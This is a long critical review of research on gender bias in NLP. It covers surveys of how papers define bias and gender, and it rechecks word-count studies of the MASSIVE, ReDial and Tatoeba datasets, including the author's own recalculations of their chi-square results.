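| Allocational harm | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harm | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlations between a system's behaviour and language typical of a group | 47 | 42 |
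| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |
| Surveys and frameworks | 20 | 20 |

The first row has the widest gap. Thirty papers raised concerns about unfairly distributed jobs, loans and the like, but only four contained a way to measure or reduce such harm. The usual reasoning was that embeddings contain stereotypes, that companies may use embeddings in software for screening résumés, and that the software may then rank women lower. Researchers measured the stereotypes but assumed the later steps. Blodgett and colleagues, who quote Bolukbasi and colleagues as one example, would rather researchers treated stereotyping as a harm in its own right than justified the work by hiring decisions that nobody had examined.

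The reviewers found no apparent moral concern in about a third of the papers (32%), and often only a concern with performance. This criticism is weaker than it sounds. One of their examples is a paper reporting that a system translated sentences about men better than other sentences, and readers can see who is harmed by that without a stated moral argument. The missing reasoning matters more when people don't agree on what the correct output would be, as with a story about a surgeon.

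Blodgett and colleagues also found that researchers used the same term for different problems. Some wrote of "racial bias" when an embedding placed African-American names near unpleasant words, and others when a filter rated tweets in African-American English as more offensive. The first problem concerns text about a group, and the second text written by its members. "Gender bias" is ambiguous in the same way, which matters when building a dataset. More sentences about women surgeons might help with the first problem, but the second calls for more women among the writers.

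They recommended drawing on research outside NLP about language and social hierarchy, stating which behaviours are harmful, how and to whom, and working with the communities the systems affect.

### Definitions of bias after 2020

Five years later, Ghosh and Wilson, in *Bias Is a Math Problem, AI Bias Is a Technical Problem*, looked for signs that researchers had followed this advice. They searched ten years of papers from the ACL Anthology, the general AI conferences NeurIPS and AAAI, and FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They screened 727 abstracts by hand and kept 189 papers, some of them about image generators rather than language. They found no working definition of bias in 155 of the 189 (82%).

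The 82% figure depends on what counts as a definition. In 61 of the 155 papers, the authors gave examples of bias instead of defining it, such as a translation system that translates every doctor as a man. In the other 94, they defined or evaluated bias purely mathematically, which Ghosh and Wilson did not accept as a working definition. Counting those 94 papers would bring the number with a definition to as many as 128 of 189, or 68%.

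There is a good case for the stricter rule. One team defined gender bias in a set of retrieved images as the scaled difference between the numbers of images of each gender. The formula is clear, but it would give an accurate set of portraits of US presidents the maximum bias score, because all of them have been men. A reader still needs to know when unequal numbers cause harm, and to whom. However, a formula lets other researchers check and dispute the result, while a general statement that bias is harmful does not.

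Because most of the papers without a definition date from the past five years, Ghosh and Wilson conclude that the field has ignored the earlier advice. They give the number of recent papers as 94 of 155 in one place and 74 of 136 in another, a majority either way. This conclusion is their weakest, because research on bias has grown so quickly that most papers are recent, with or without a definition. To show that habits had not changed, they would have to compare the share of papers without a definition before and after 2020.

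They also object to treating bias as bad by definition. They use "bias" for any leaning or opinion, and "harm" for its bad effects. For example, a program that offered flu vaccines to old people first would be biased by age, but justifiably. The distinction is sensible, but it makes their count harder to interpret, because most readers will understand a researcher who uses "bias" to mean unfairness, even if the paper doesn't define it.

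### Measures that nobody can act on

*Metrics for What, Metrics for Whom* (Delobelle, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) coincidentally also reviews 146 papers, but the set is different. It includes only papers that proposed a way of measuring bias, and 72% of them date from after 2020, so most cannot be in the earlier set. Su Lin Blodgett is an author of both reviews.

Delobelle and colleagues asked whether a measure is actionable, meaning that its results let someone make an informed decision. Their example is Amazon, which began developing a program to rank job applicants in 2014 and discovered that it ranked women lower. The company edited the program to make it neutral towards certain terms, later stopped using it to rank people, and kept a much reduced version for chores such as removing duplicate profiles. People outside the company did not know about the results at the time, so applicants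 could not withdraw and regulators could not intervene.

Two of the researchers selected the papers to include from 1,181 candidates in the ACL Anthology and two earlier surveys. They first screened the same 140 papers and compared their choices. Their agreement was 0.76 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is respectable agreement on which papers belonged in the review, but it doesn't measure whether other readers would have found the same information missing from those papers.

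For each paper, the reviewers extracted any passage on the measure's purpose, the idea of bias behind it, the range of possible scores, the ideal score, the intended use and the measure's reliability. In 25% of the papers, they could not work out what kind of bias the authors meant to measure. In 24%, the authors did not separate their idea of bias from how they measured it, most often because they treated an existing test as a definition. Almost half (47%) did not mention an intended use.

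Authors named an ideal score in 77% of the papers, but discussed or interpreted it in only about a third of those (a quarter of the whole set). StereoSet, a well-known test of stereotyping, is one of the better cases. Its makers explain that an ideal model would choose stereotyped and anti-stereotyped completions equally often, for a score of 50. Developers can use this to judge whether a change brings a model closer to the ideal, but not whether a model that scores 60 is fit to help with hiring.

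A measure is reliable if it gives similar results when someone repeats it or slightly rewords the test sentences. Delobelle and colleagues report in their text that 28 papers discuss reliability, but their breakdown by motive puts the number at 59. Even by the higher count, most papers don't discuss it. If a small change of wording can move a score by several points, a company cannot tell whether its new dataset has improved the model.

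Ghosh and Wilson found no definition of bias in 82% of the papers they reviewed, while Delobelle and colleagues could not identify the intended bias in 25% of theirs, or at most about half if papers that confused the idea with the test are included. The second figure may be lower partly because people who propose a measure take more care to explain what it measures. But much of the gap probably comes from the coding rules, since Ghosh and Wilson required an explicit definition in words, while Delobelle and colleagues looked for any passage that described the idea. The claim that most NLP researchers don't define bias therefore depends on what counts as a definition. It is safer to conclude that many researchers fail to say who is harmed and how, because both reviews found this under different rules.

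Both reviews also contain evidence that researchers cite the critique without following it. Ghosh and Wilson note that *Language (Technology) is Power* had more than 1,400 citations, but they found only three papers that explicitly refer to its advice when defining bias. Delobelle and colleagues could not identify the intended bias in some papers, and about a third of those papers also cite the critique. In 2020, Chivukula and Gray traced citations of Bardzell's founding paper on feminist HCI and similarly found that researchers cited it more than they used it.

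There is also a gap between research and products. Of the 189 papers Ghosh and Wilson reviewed, 163 offered a new method or benchmark for reducing bias, but only 20 gave advice on applying the findings in a real system. Ghosh and Wilson acknowledge that conferences limit the length of papers and that researchers may talk to developers privately afterwards, which a count of published advice will miss.

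### What researchers mean by gender

Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022), in *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research*, asked what researchers thought they were measuring when they measured gender bias. They read 176 papers in two rounds. The first round covered 126 papers collected in mid-2020, 115 of them from Blodgett and colleagues' list, so the two reviews share many papers and are not independent evidence. For the second round, they found 85 suitable papers from 2020 and 2021 and drew 50 at random.

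Devinney and colleagues recorded each paper's definition of gender if it gave one, and otherwise inferred a definition from the method. For example, a method that counts only "he" and "she" treats gender as binary, regardless of what the team believes. The reviewers could assign several codes to one paper.

| What the reviewers looked for | First round (126 papers) | Second round (50 papers) |
|---|---|---|
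| Considers only men and women | 118 (94%) | 41 (82%) |
| Does not clearly define gender | 62 (49%) | 24 (48%) |
| Assumes a fundamental difference between men and women | 12 (10%) | 1 (2%) |
| Includes trans people in theory and method | 1 (1%) | 7 (14%) |
| Includes non-binary genders in theory and method | 1 (1%) | 4 (8%) |
| Acknowledges that gender is not binary but uses a method that is | About a fifth | About a third |

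Seven more papers in the first round did not indicate what their authors meant by gender. The one remaining paper, Cao and Daumé's study of pronouns, included trans people throughout.

Some assumptions were easy to miss because they were built into word lists. Several teams used a published list of words "associated with gender by definition" that included "uterus", "penis" and "testosterone", so their measure of gender rested partly on anatomy. Others relied on pairs of words that supposedly differ only in gender. "Bachelor" and "spinster" make a poor pair because "spinster" is an insult and "bachelor" also appears in the names of degrees.

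Three papers describe sentences like "he gave birth" as meaningless, nonsensical or biologically inaccurate. Some trans men give birth, so the sentence is unusual but can be true. If an engineer removes such sentences from a dataset as errors, a model will have even less chance of learning that they can be true.

Researchers who acknowledged the problem usually did so in a footnote or among the limitations. Sun and colleagues wrote in 2019 that future work should consider non-binary genders, but defined gender bias as a preference for one gender "over the other". Ghosh and Wilson found that 138 of the 151 papers on gender in their set covered only men and women, and that in 114 of those 138 (83%) the authors named this as a limitation. That rate is far higher than Devinney and colleagues found in either round, though the samples differ. Part of the rise may be due to the main NLP conferences,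 which began to require a section on limitations in about 2022.

Acknowledging the gap is still useful because it warns readers not to apply the result to people the study left out, and it partly meets Haraway's demand that knowers say where they are looking from. But when over a hundred teams disclose the same gap, nobody learns anything more about non-binary people.

Researchers most often said they studied two genders because the labelled data had two. This is the strongest support these reviews offer for building different datasets, since a dataset with more genders would remove that reason. Dayanık and Padó, in a 2021 paper that Devinney and colleagues quote, assumed a male/female classification "to be compatible with existing datasets". Each new study that does this makes the binary more standard and gives the next team another reason to keep it.

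Devinney and colleagues had met this problem in an earlier study of English and Swedish news, where their category for people who were neither men nor women mostly contained mixed groups. They then collected text from another source with enough non-binary people in it to analyse. Other teams had the data but lacked a suitable method, so new data would help them less than it would help teams without enough data. Two groups ran experiments with singular "they" but could not compare the results with those for "he" and "she", partly because models tended to treat "they" as a plural. Ramesh and colleagues, studying translation between Hindi and English, tried to extend existing measures beyond masculine and feminine, but many of those measures compare exactly two things.

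Devinney and colleagues' review also rests on a theory of gender, the philosopher Judith Butler's view that gender is something people repeatedly do, including through how they speak, rather than something they are. All three reviewers describe themselves as white academics in Sweden. The first author, who is queer and gender non-conforming, expects to notice more readily than others when researchers assume that nobody is trans. Reviewers with another theory would probably count the same number of papers using only "he" and "she", though they might not consider that usage a fault. The count of papers that assume a fundamental difference between men and women is more open to dispute, because a reader has to judge what the researchers took for granted.

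### The cost of studying gender alone

NLP researchers study gender bias more than any other kind, though they may define gender poorly. In Ghosh and Wilson's set of papers, 151 dealt with gender, 57 with race or ethnicity, 39 with age, 36 with religion and 25 with nationality. Some authors explained that they used gender as a convenient example and expected their methods to carry over to other groups.

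Feminist critics object to this on the basis of intersectionality, the idea that forms of disadvantage such as sexism and racism combine into effects that neither produces alone. Suppose that equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men apply for a job, and that a screening program accepts every Black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else. The program has accepted half the applicants of each gender and each race, so separate tests for gender bias and racial bias would find none, even though it rejected every Black woman. Ghosh and Wilson borrow the term "fairness gerrymandering" for systems that look fair when judged by a few chosen categories of identity but are still unfair to other people.

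They found 34 papers (18%) on gender together with race or ethnicity. Devinney and colleagues report that even researchers who examined several kinds of bias nearly always examined them one at a time, and that the exceptions mostly concerned race and gender in the United States. Ghosh and Wilson do not accept missing datasets as an excuse. They cite a study of caste stereotypes in an image generator, in which the researcher examined the generator's output instead of waiting for a labelled dataset.

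### Scoring papers on data feminism

These reviewers all chose papers about bias, so they sampled work by researchers who already had some interest in the subject. *Applying Data Feminism Principles to Assess Bias in English and Arabic NLP* (2025), a FAccT conference paper, instead sampled papers at random from many areas of NLP in both languages. It turned the principles of data feminism into a codebook, a written set of criteria with five-point scales, and used it to score how each paper's authors positioned their datasets.

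Most papers scored near 1 on average, and a small group by researchers who had made ethical interventions scored very high. Low scores are less surprising here than in a sample of papers about bias, since someone writing about faster grammatical analysis may not think bias is relevant. Feminists argue that it is, because the same people wrote the newspaper text in a dataset, however the dataset is used. The split suggests that attention to social bias has become a specialism, which most people who make or use datasets can leave to others.

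The scores have a limitation for dataset builders because they depend on what authors write about their data. A team could raise its score considerably by describing its sources, without changing any sentences in the dataset.

The researchers also used their experience with the codebook to design a prototype form for standardised bias reports, which appears to be Computing for Social Good's *Data Feminism Bias Report Generator*. A dataset's makers enter the text's source, language, dialect, formality, and genre or platform. They give separate dates for when the text was written and when it was collected, which would show, for example, that a dataset from 2024 consists of posts from 2008. The form then suggests biases known to affect that kind of source. For Wikipedia, it can include the fact that 81% of editors are men.

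This approach suits the problem the reviews describe. Most NLP researchers will not read sociology before they release a dataset, but they might spend ten minutes on a form that includes some of the relevant ideas. With data statements and datasheets, two earlier formats for describing datasets, researchers have to find more of those ideas themselves.

The suggestions can mislead, however, because a figure for a whole website may be wrong for the part someone collected. Articles on nursing, for example, may have a different mix of editors from articles on football. Coverage is also limited so far. The fullest entries are those for Reddit and Wikipedia among the sources, and those for Arabic and Chinese among the dialects. The list of languages includes only the 20 most widely spoken, so makers of a dataset in a smaller language, who have the least published research to draw on, would have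 to write the report themselves.

### Signs of change

The clearest improvement is in the range of languages. In Devinney and colleagues' first round, 82.5% of the papers dealt only with English. In the second, 42% dealt with other languages. In their 2021 survey of 304 papers, Stańczak and Augenstein still listed the concentration on English and a few other well-resourced languages as one of the field's four main limitations. In 2025, the *Proceedings of the 6th Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* included work on translation between Nepali and English, and other papers that year covered Bangla, Amharic and Maltese. The wider range matters because methods developed on English often work badly in languages with grammatical gender or different stereotypes.

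The treatment of gender has improved too, but by less. The share of papers limited to men and women fell from 94% to 82% between Devinney and colleagues' two rounds. Drawing 50 papers at random from 85 gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall. The change in method is a more serious concern, because the first set came mostly from an existing bibliography and the second from a keyword search, which may have found different kinds of papers. In more than half of the nine second-round papers with an inclusive theory of gender, the researchers had trouble putting it into practice, for instance because few non-binary people took part.

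Rules may have done more than criticism to change how researchers write. In 2020 the organisers of the second workshop on gender bias required every submission to include a bias statement explaining what harm the authors were studying and who suffered it. Reviewers from the humanities and social sciences assessed the statements. Delobelle and colleagues found such statements in 36% of the papers they reviewed. Devinney and colleagues warn that the requirement can become a formality, and think it works best when researchers use the statement to plan a study instead of adding it at the end.

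Some newer work does use ideas from outside engineering. One paper in the 2025 *Proceedings of the 6th Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* presents MARB, a dataset for studying reporting bias, which is writers' habit of leaving the default unstated. People who submit to a workshop on gender bias are not typical of NLP, though, and an opinion paper in the same volume argues that NLP researchers still largely ignore how stereotyping works.

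## Counting gendered words in voice-assistant and translation datasets

Counting gendered words is a quick way to examine what a dataset contains, which reviews of published papers don't show. A program finds every match for a list of words that people associate with women or with men, and researchers compare the totals. Seaborn and colleagues did this for two datasets that developers use to build voice assistants. They then read the matches in context, decided that many had nothing to do with gender, and counted again. Both datasets looked feminine on the first count and masculine on the second, so the study is as informative about word lists as it is about the data.

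### What the two datasets contain

The newer dataset, MASSIVE, comes from Amazon. FitzGerald, Hench and colleagues (2022) started from an English collection of commands for a household assistant and paid professional translators to translate it into 50 more languages. A typical entry is "wake me up at five am this week", with labels for what the user wants (to set an alarm) and for the details (the time and date). The English part has about 114,000 words.

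ReDial is older and about twelve times as large. For *Towards Deep Conversational Recommendations*, Li, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues (2018) paired crowdworkers from five English-speaking countries and paid each 50 cents per conversation. One worker asked for a film and the other recommended some. They had to use formal language, mention at least four films and talk about nothing else. Workers tagged each film title, and the message shows the tag as a number, so a tagged mention of *Wonder Woman* should not add to the count for "woman". Researchers still use the dataset to test recommendation systems, as in *A Standardized Re-evaluation of Conversational Recommender Systems on the ReDial Dataset* (2026).

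ReDial includes both sides of a conversation, so developers can use it to train a system to talk. MASSIVE includes only what people say to a device, and a model trained on it learns to produce labels such as "set an alarm". ReDial is therefore much more relevant to Seaborn and colleagues' worry about how Alexa will speak to children. They themselves suggest that developers may need separate datasets for how assistants speak and how people speak to them. A skew in MASSIVE could still do harm if, for example, software understood "call my wife" better than "call my husband" because it had seen more examples of the first. Finding out would require measuring the software's errors.

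### Two word lists

Seaborn and colleagues began with implicitly gendered language, words that only hint at a gender. They found only two lists of such words, and neither came from research on voice assistants.

Roberts and Utych (2020) made a list of gendered words for *Linking Gender, Language, and Partisanship*, a study of how American politicians speak. Crowdworkers rated words on a seven-point scale from feminine to masculine. At the looser of two cut-offs, 77 words counted as masculine, including "tough" and "athletic", and 36 as feminine, including "cute" and "love". Roberts and Utych found that Republican men were the most likely to rate words as more masculine, so the result depends partly on who does the rating.

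The other list comes from Gaucher, Friesen and Kay's *Evidence That Gendered Wording in Job Advertisements Exists and Sustains Gender Inequality* (2011), which feminist HCI researchers often cite. The list draws on psychologists' published lists of traits. Its 42 masculine entries include "active" and "decisive", and its 40 feminine entries include "kind", "warm" and "quiet".

| Word list | MASSIVE, masculine | MASSIVE, feminine | ReDial, masculine | ReDial, feminine |
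|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political speech (Roberts and Utych) | 93 | 79 | 1,696 | 10,724 |
| Job advertisements (Gaucher and colleagues) | 13 | 74 | 91 | 4,237 |
| Both lists combined | 106 | 152 | 1,787 | 14,910 |
| Combined, without 44 ambiguous words | 54 | 12 | 1,344 | 1,128 |

(The paper's summary tables print the overall totals for the job-advertisement list in the wrong columns. The figures above follow its text and its breakdown of the data.)

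MASSIVE leans slightly masculine by the first list but overwhelmingly feminine by the second. ReDial looks feminine by both lists, at more than eight to one when the lists are combined. Seaborn and colleagues wrote that they had no confidence in these results, and went back to the sentences in the datasets.

### "Warm" weather and "kind of" music

In MASSIVE, people said "warm" almost only when they asked about the weather. In both datasets, "kind" nearly always meant "type", as in "what kind of music?" A program that matches spellings cannot distinguish this "kind" from the one in "a kind nurse". Gaucher and colleagues could reasonably ignore this problem because they studied job advertisements, where "warm" usually describes a person.

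Three such words make up 89% of the feminine matches in ReDial. "Love" occurs 6,462 times, "kind" 3,801 times and "hope" 3,028 times.

To deal with this, Seaborn and colleagues made their own list, AVA (Ambiguity for Virtual Assistants). The first author read through the datasets and picked out words from the two older lists that might be ambiguous. Three of the researchers then judged each word separately and discussed disagreements until they reached consensus. A word qualified if it lacked the expected gender association when people talk to an assistant, or if it had that association in at least one match and lacked it in at least one other. "Strength", for example, described both a volume setting and a very strong man. They chose 44 of 185 words. The older lists had classed 26 of the 44 as masculine and 18 as feminine.

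The three judges agreed almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.988, where 1 is complete agreement. Harding's point about shared assumptions applies here too, since three colleagues working on the same question are more likely to share an assumption than three strangers are.

They then deleted all 44 words from the combined list and counted again. This removed every match for those words, including any that were about gender. More of the deleted words were masculine, but the feminine ones appeared far more often. In ReDial, the deletions removed 13,782 feminine matches and only 443 masculine ones, which is why the balance shifted toward masculine words.

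Seaborn and colleagues recommend AVA as more than a list of words to delete. A developer could also use it to find sentences that need human review, or even to add ambiguous words on purpose. Finding sentences for review is probably its best use. "Warm" is a poor sign of femininity in a question about the weather, for example, but a person who sees the word flagged can quickly tell whether it is gendered there.

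### How much rests on a few words

Seaborn and colleagues used a chi-square test to check whether chance could explain the remaining difference. The test compares the observed counts with the counts one would expect if masculine and feminine matches were equally likely. MASSIVE had 66 matches left, so the expected count is 33 for each:

χ² = (54 − 33)² / 33 + (12 − 33)² / 33 = 26.73

With two categories, a value above 3.84 would come up by chance less than one time in twenty. The statistic for ReDial is 18.87. The researchers conclude that both datasets have an implicit masculine bias, which is small relative to the total number of words.

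They did not report how the result changes without the most frequent words. The recalculations below are not theirs, but use only their published counts.

"Dog" accounts for 25 of the 54 masculine matches in MASSIVE. Without it, the count is 29 to 12 and the statistic falls to 7.05, which is still significant. "Active", which can describe an alarm as well as a person, accounts for another seven. Without both words, the count is 22 to 12 and the statistic is 2.94, so the difference could reasonably be due to chance.

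Seaborn and colleagues expected about ten mentions of cats, based on pet ownership figures, but found fewer. They suggested that people associate dogs with masculinity and give them more attention. That may be true, but someone who asks an assistant about a dog is most likely just asking about the animal, and "dog" seems to meet the test for ambiguity as well as "love" does.

The ReDial counts are just as sensitive to which words are on the list. Deleting "warm" is easy to defend because the word means something different in a weather report than in a description of a person. Deleting "love" is harder to defend. In "I do love scary movies" it keeps a common meaning, and whether that way of talking is feminine is a question about speakers. With "love" back on the list, ReDial would have 7,590 feminine matches and 1,344 masculine ones. "Guy" accounts for 300 of the masculine matches, although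 people often use it for anyone. If "guy" were also removed and "love" stayed off the list, feminine matches would lead by 1,128 to 1,044.

The political list also includes "man" and "woman", which name a gender outright and so do not fit the definition of implicitly gendered language. Without "man", "guy" and "woman", ReDial has 679 masculine and 987 feminine matches. On a strict reading of the definition, the dataset leans feminine even after the ambiguous words are removed.

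The expected split of 33 to 33 does not account for the different lengths of the lists, which together have roughly 119 masculine entries and 76 feminine ones. If matches were proportional to the number of entries, 66 of them would divide into about 40 masculine and 26 feminine. The statistic for MASSIVE would then be about 12, or 1.7 without "dog". This correction is crude, since some words are much more common than others, but no cruder than assuming an even split.

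Gaucher and colleagues' results show why an even split is a poor standard. In their sample of 493 online job advertisements, those for nurses, bookkeepers and other jobs held mostly by women contained 0.70% masculine words and 0.67% feminine ones. Judged against an even split, these advertisements would be slightly masculine. Gaucher and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing occupations. Advertisements for jobs held mostly by men contained 0.97% masculine words, clearly more than 0.70%, while the difference in feminine words was not significant. A similar comparison for voice assistants would need a second collection of commands alongside MASSIVE, perhaps from different speakers.

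A chi-square test also assumes that the matches are independent. According to Li and colleagues, 956 workers wrote the roughly 182,000 messages in ReDial, or about 190 each. One worker who opens every conversation with "hey guys" can add dozens of matches. The uncertainty is therefore larger than the published statistics imply, but measuring how much larger would require grouping the matches by worker.

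The datasets may still have a masculine bias, but these two lists cannot settle the question. Seaborn and colleagues are inconsistent about which dataset is worse, naming MASSIVE in their results and suggesting ReDial in their discussion. There is some support for each, since MASSIVE has the more lopsided ratio, while ReDial has about twice as many masculine matches per 100,000 words (98 against 47).

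Some newer studies build in checks on their word lists. For *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025), people reviewed a list of paired words such as "actor" and "actress" before the researchers counted anything, although the approved list still pairs "bloke" with "wench". *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) uses 21 words for each gender and repeats its analysis with two other lists, one containing only first names. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking the words that define a gender scale for ambiguity before building it.

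### Pronouns, marked words and names

Seaborn and colleagues then counted words that do name a gender (pronouns, first names, and "marked" words such as "cowgirl" and "policeman") to see whether the datasets mention men more often than women.

| What they counted | MASSIVE, masculine | MASSIVE, feminine | ReDial, masculine | ReDial, feminine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 71 | 50 | 3,501 | 1,411 |
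| Marked words, shorter list (409 words) | 185 | 243 | 6,691 | 3,154 |
| Marked words, longer list (6,244 words) | 252 | 195 | 6,122 | 2,840 |
| First names | 3,328 | 3,554 | 49,909 | 15,528 |

The results for MASSIVE are mixed. Its pronouns lean masculine, but not significantly. The two lists of marked words give conflicting results, and feminine names slightly outnumber masculine ones. ReDial leans masculine on every row, by at least two to one. This is the most solid result in the study because it doesn't depend on judging whether a word like "tough" is masculine.

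The source of ReDial's skew is less clear. "Actor" and "actors" are among its most frequent marked words, and people use both for performers of any gender. The workers were also talking about films, and if the films they liked had mostly male stars and heroes, accurate conversations about them would mention more men. A developer who wanted a more balanced dataset could ask for a wider range of films, whereas hiring different workers might change little.

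Family words also complicate these counts. "Husband" occurs 191 times in ReDial, and each use adds to the masculine total, although most people who write "my husband" are women. Such a count measures whom people mention and is weak evidence of who is speaking. Blodgett and colleagues found that research papers conflate the two under the term "gender bias".

In MASSIVE, "mom" accounts for 63 of the 243 feminine matches on the shorter list, followed by "wife" and "mother". Seaborn and colleagues read this as a subtle form of masculine bias, because the women in the data appear mainly as relatives of the speaker, in line with conventional ideas about the heterosexual family. The idea is plausible, but the count doesn't support it, because if more masculine words and more feminine words both indicate masculine bias, no count could be evidence against it. One could test the idea by checking whether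 men in MASSIVE also appear mainly as relatives, or more often as colleagues, doctors and bosses.

Names were the least reliable category. The list came from US census records and includes "Great" as a masculine name. ReDial's users wrote "great" 14,330 times, mostly no doubt about films, and this one word makes up 29% of the masculine names. Leaving it out still gives more than twice as many masculine names as feminine ones. But the list matches about one word in fifteen in ReDial, far more than people ordinarily use names, so "Great" is unlikely to be the only false match. "Awesome" added another 1,604 to the gender-neutral names. The longer list of marked words had a similar fault, in that its most frequent match in MASSIVE was "amazon", presumably the company. (The paper's table also swaps the totals for feminine and neutral names in ReDial. The text and the breakdown both give 15,528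 as the feminine figure.)

"They" outnumbered both "he" and "she" in the two datasets. Seaborn and colleagues call this encouraging but point out that a program can't distinguish between the different uses of "they". In one command it refers to the unknown sender of an email, and in another it refers to the emails. Searches for neopronouns returned only 8 matches in MASSIVE and 112 in ReDial, and many of these were typing errors or the "em" in "tell 'em".

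### Japanese and English pronouns in Tatoeba

In *"I'm" Lost in Translation*, Seaborn and Kim (2023) applied the method to 255,675 pairs of English and Japanese sentences from Tatoeba, a free collection of sentences that volunteers write and translate. Developers use Tatoeba to train translation and other language systems. Seaborn and Kim used software to pick out the pronouns, sorted them into masculine, feminine and ambiguous (which includes "I", "you", "it" and "they"), and then compared the two sentences in each pair.

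| Pronouns in the English sentence | Pairs | No pronoun in Japanese | Only ambiguous | Only masculine | Only feminine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only ambiguous | 129,703 | 73,328 | 42,657 | 11,220 | 96 |
| Only masculine | 27,851 | 4,504 | 476 | 21,798 | 15 |
| Only feminine | 11,484 | 1,242 | 48 | 2 | 9,771 |

(The rows don't add up to the number of pairs because some Japanese sentences have pronouns of more than one kind.)

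More than half of the sentences with ambiguous pronouns have no pronoun in Japanese. This is the largest figure but the least worrying, because Japanese speakers usually leave out "I" and "you" when the context makes them clear. Outright reversals are rare, with only two pairs that have a feminine English sentence and a masculine Japanese one, and only fifteen that have the opposite.

Where the English has only an ambiguous pronoun, the Japanese has a masculine one in 11,220 pairs (8.7%) and a feminine one in 96 (0.07%). Seaborn and Kim take this as evidence of masculine bias in translation.

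A translator who turns "I" into Japanese can write *watashi*, which people of any gender use, or leave the pronoun out. The translator can also choose *boku*, which mostly men and boys use, or *atashi*, which mostly women use. Choosing *boku* makes the speaker sound male, even though the English "I" doesn't indicate gender.

But the masculine list has 21 forms and the feminine list only three, and some of the 21 don't mark the gender of the person they refer to. *Kimi* and *omae* both mean "you". People associate them with male speakers, but a man can say either to a woman. Translating "you" as *kimi* may therefore hint that a man is speaking, but it doesn't mark the person addressed as male. The pronoun *kare* ("he") does refer to a man, so the masculine category mixes the gender of the person a sentence is about with the style of the person speaking.

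*Karera*, the usual Japanese word for "they", is another awkward case because Seaborn and Kim class it as masculine in one spelling and ambiguous in another. Calling it masculine is defensible because it comes from the word for "he" and is also used for mixed groups, much like "guys" in English, but the classification should not depend on the spelling. Seaborn and Kim did not publish how many of the 11,220 pairs involve each pronoun, so it is unclear how much of the total comes from *boku* and how much from *kimi* and *karera*.

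The direction of translation is an even bigger uncertainty. Tatoeba's volunteers translate both ways, and Seaborn and Kim could not tell which sentence in a pair came first. If a Japanese contributor wrote a sentence with *boku*, its English translator would have to write "I", which has no masculine form. The pair would then count among the 11,220, even though no translator had added the masculine gender. Seaborn and Kim acknowledge this and recommend repeating the study on data with a known source language, but their hypotheses and conclusion still describe a change from English to Japanese.

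Masculine pronouns outnumber feminine ones by 43,453 to 19,025 in the English sentences and by 50,350 to 17,123 in the Japanese. These totals describe what is in Tatoeba today, so the uncertainty about who translated what doesn't affect them. The Japanese totals are still subject to the problems with *kimi* and *karera*.

Their third hypothesis was that there would be "a masculine bias in pronoun translation". In a single paragraph they report that the results support the hypothesis and also that they reject it. The contradiction seems to come from two readings of "masculine bias". If it means that translators change or drop masculine pronouns more often than others, the results count against it, since 63% of masculine pronouns matched across the two languages, compared with 41% of all the rest. The results clearly support the hypothesis if it means that ambiguous pronouns correspond to masculine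 ones more often than to feminine ones.

### A placeholder for pronouns

Tatoeba often stores several translations of the same sentence, so its volunteers could in principle add a version for every pronoun. Seaborn and Kim think this would make the files too large. They propose replacing the pronoun with a placeholder, [p], that stands for a list of suitable pronouns. Their example is "[p] is not just interested, [p]'s crazy about it", whose Japanese counterpart has no pronoun. Volunteers would type [p], and experienced contributors would refine it where necessary. A sentence about a real person with known pronouns would get a restricted placeholder, so the software could not misgender them.

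The idea is attractive for sentences like this one. If the Japanese sentence omits who is crazy about something, an English translation with "he" adds information, and replacing "he" with [p] removes it. Users of the dataset could also add new pronouns to the list without editing thousands of sentences.

Filling in the example with "they" gives "they is not just interested, they's crazy about it", so the software would have to adjust the verbs as well. It would also need separate placeholders for "he", "him", "his" and "himself", because one symbol cannot stand for all four.

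Pronouns are harder to replace with a placeholder in sentences about two people. In "Anna told Tom that she was late", readers can tell from "she" that Anna was late. If [p] replaces "she", either of them could have been late, so a volunteer would have to label the placeholder with the person it refers to. Other words can also indicate gender, so a sentence like "[p] is my husband" needs a shorter list of pronouns than most.

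Japanese poses a different problem because its pronouns also express politeness and closeness. Swapping *watashi* for *ore* in a letter to a bank manager would make the writer sound rude, whatever their gender. Volunteers would have to match the list of suitable pronouns to the tone of each sentence, which is a lot of work. Seaborn and Kim suggest that an AI-driven interface could prompt contributors or insert the placeholders itself, and they leave the detailed rules to later work.

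The placeholder also erases the contributor's original wording and the evidence of bias in it. MASSIVE keeps the original words alongside its labels for times and dates. If Tatoeba stored pronoun alternatives the same way, developers could generate balanced versions of a sentence and researchers could still count how often contributors wrote "he".

### From counts to effects

These counts do not show whether the wording affects anyone. Seaborn and colleagues find the gendered language in their datasets troubling but say they cannot evaluate its effect. The main reason to expect an effect from implicit words is Gaucher and colleagues' laboratory work, in which masculine wording made job advertisements less appealing to women. When they gave 43 students job advertisements with masculine wording, the students estimated that 43% of the people in those jobs were women. With feminine wording, the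 estimate was 49%.

Those advertisements were much more heavily gendered than ordinary text. Masculine words made up 8.4% of the words in the masculine versions, compared with about 1% in real advertisements for jobs held mostly by men. In MASSIVE, the masculine words left after the deletions make up about 0.05% of all words.

Larger tests outside the laboratory have not found the effect. According to MIT Sloan, Emilio Castilla and Hye Jin Rho analysed a large dataset from an online recruiting platform and found that such wording made a negligible difference to whether men and women applied. They also ran an experiment in which 2,500 job seekers each saw a masculine, feminine or neutral version of the same posting. WIA Report's *Study Finds That Altering Gender-Based Language in Job Postings Does Little* (2023) says that the wording was not significantly linked, in statistical terms, to how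 likely women were to apply.

Words that name a gender seem to matter more. *The Gender of Opportunity* (Gorny, Nieken and Trenkle, 2026) reports a field experiment on a German job platform. German job titles traditionally use the masculine form for everyone, and replacing it with a gender-fair form raised women's applications in business and management by roughly half, without reducing men's. Because these studies looked at job seekers rather than users of voice assistants, they can only suggest that ReDial's surplus of "he" and "actor" deserves more attention than mentions of dogs in MASSIVE.

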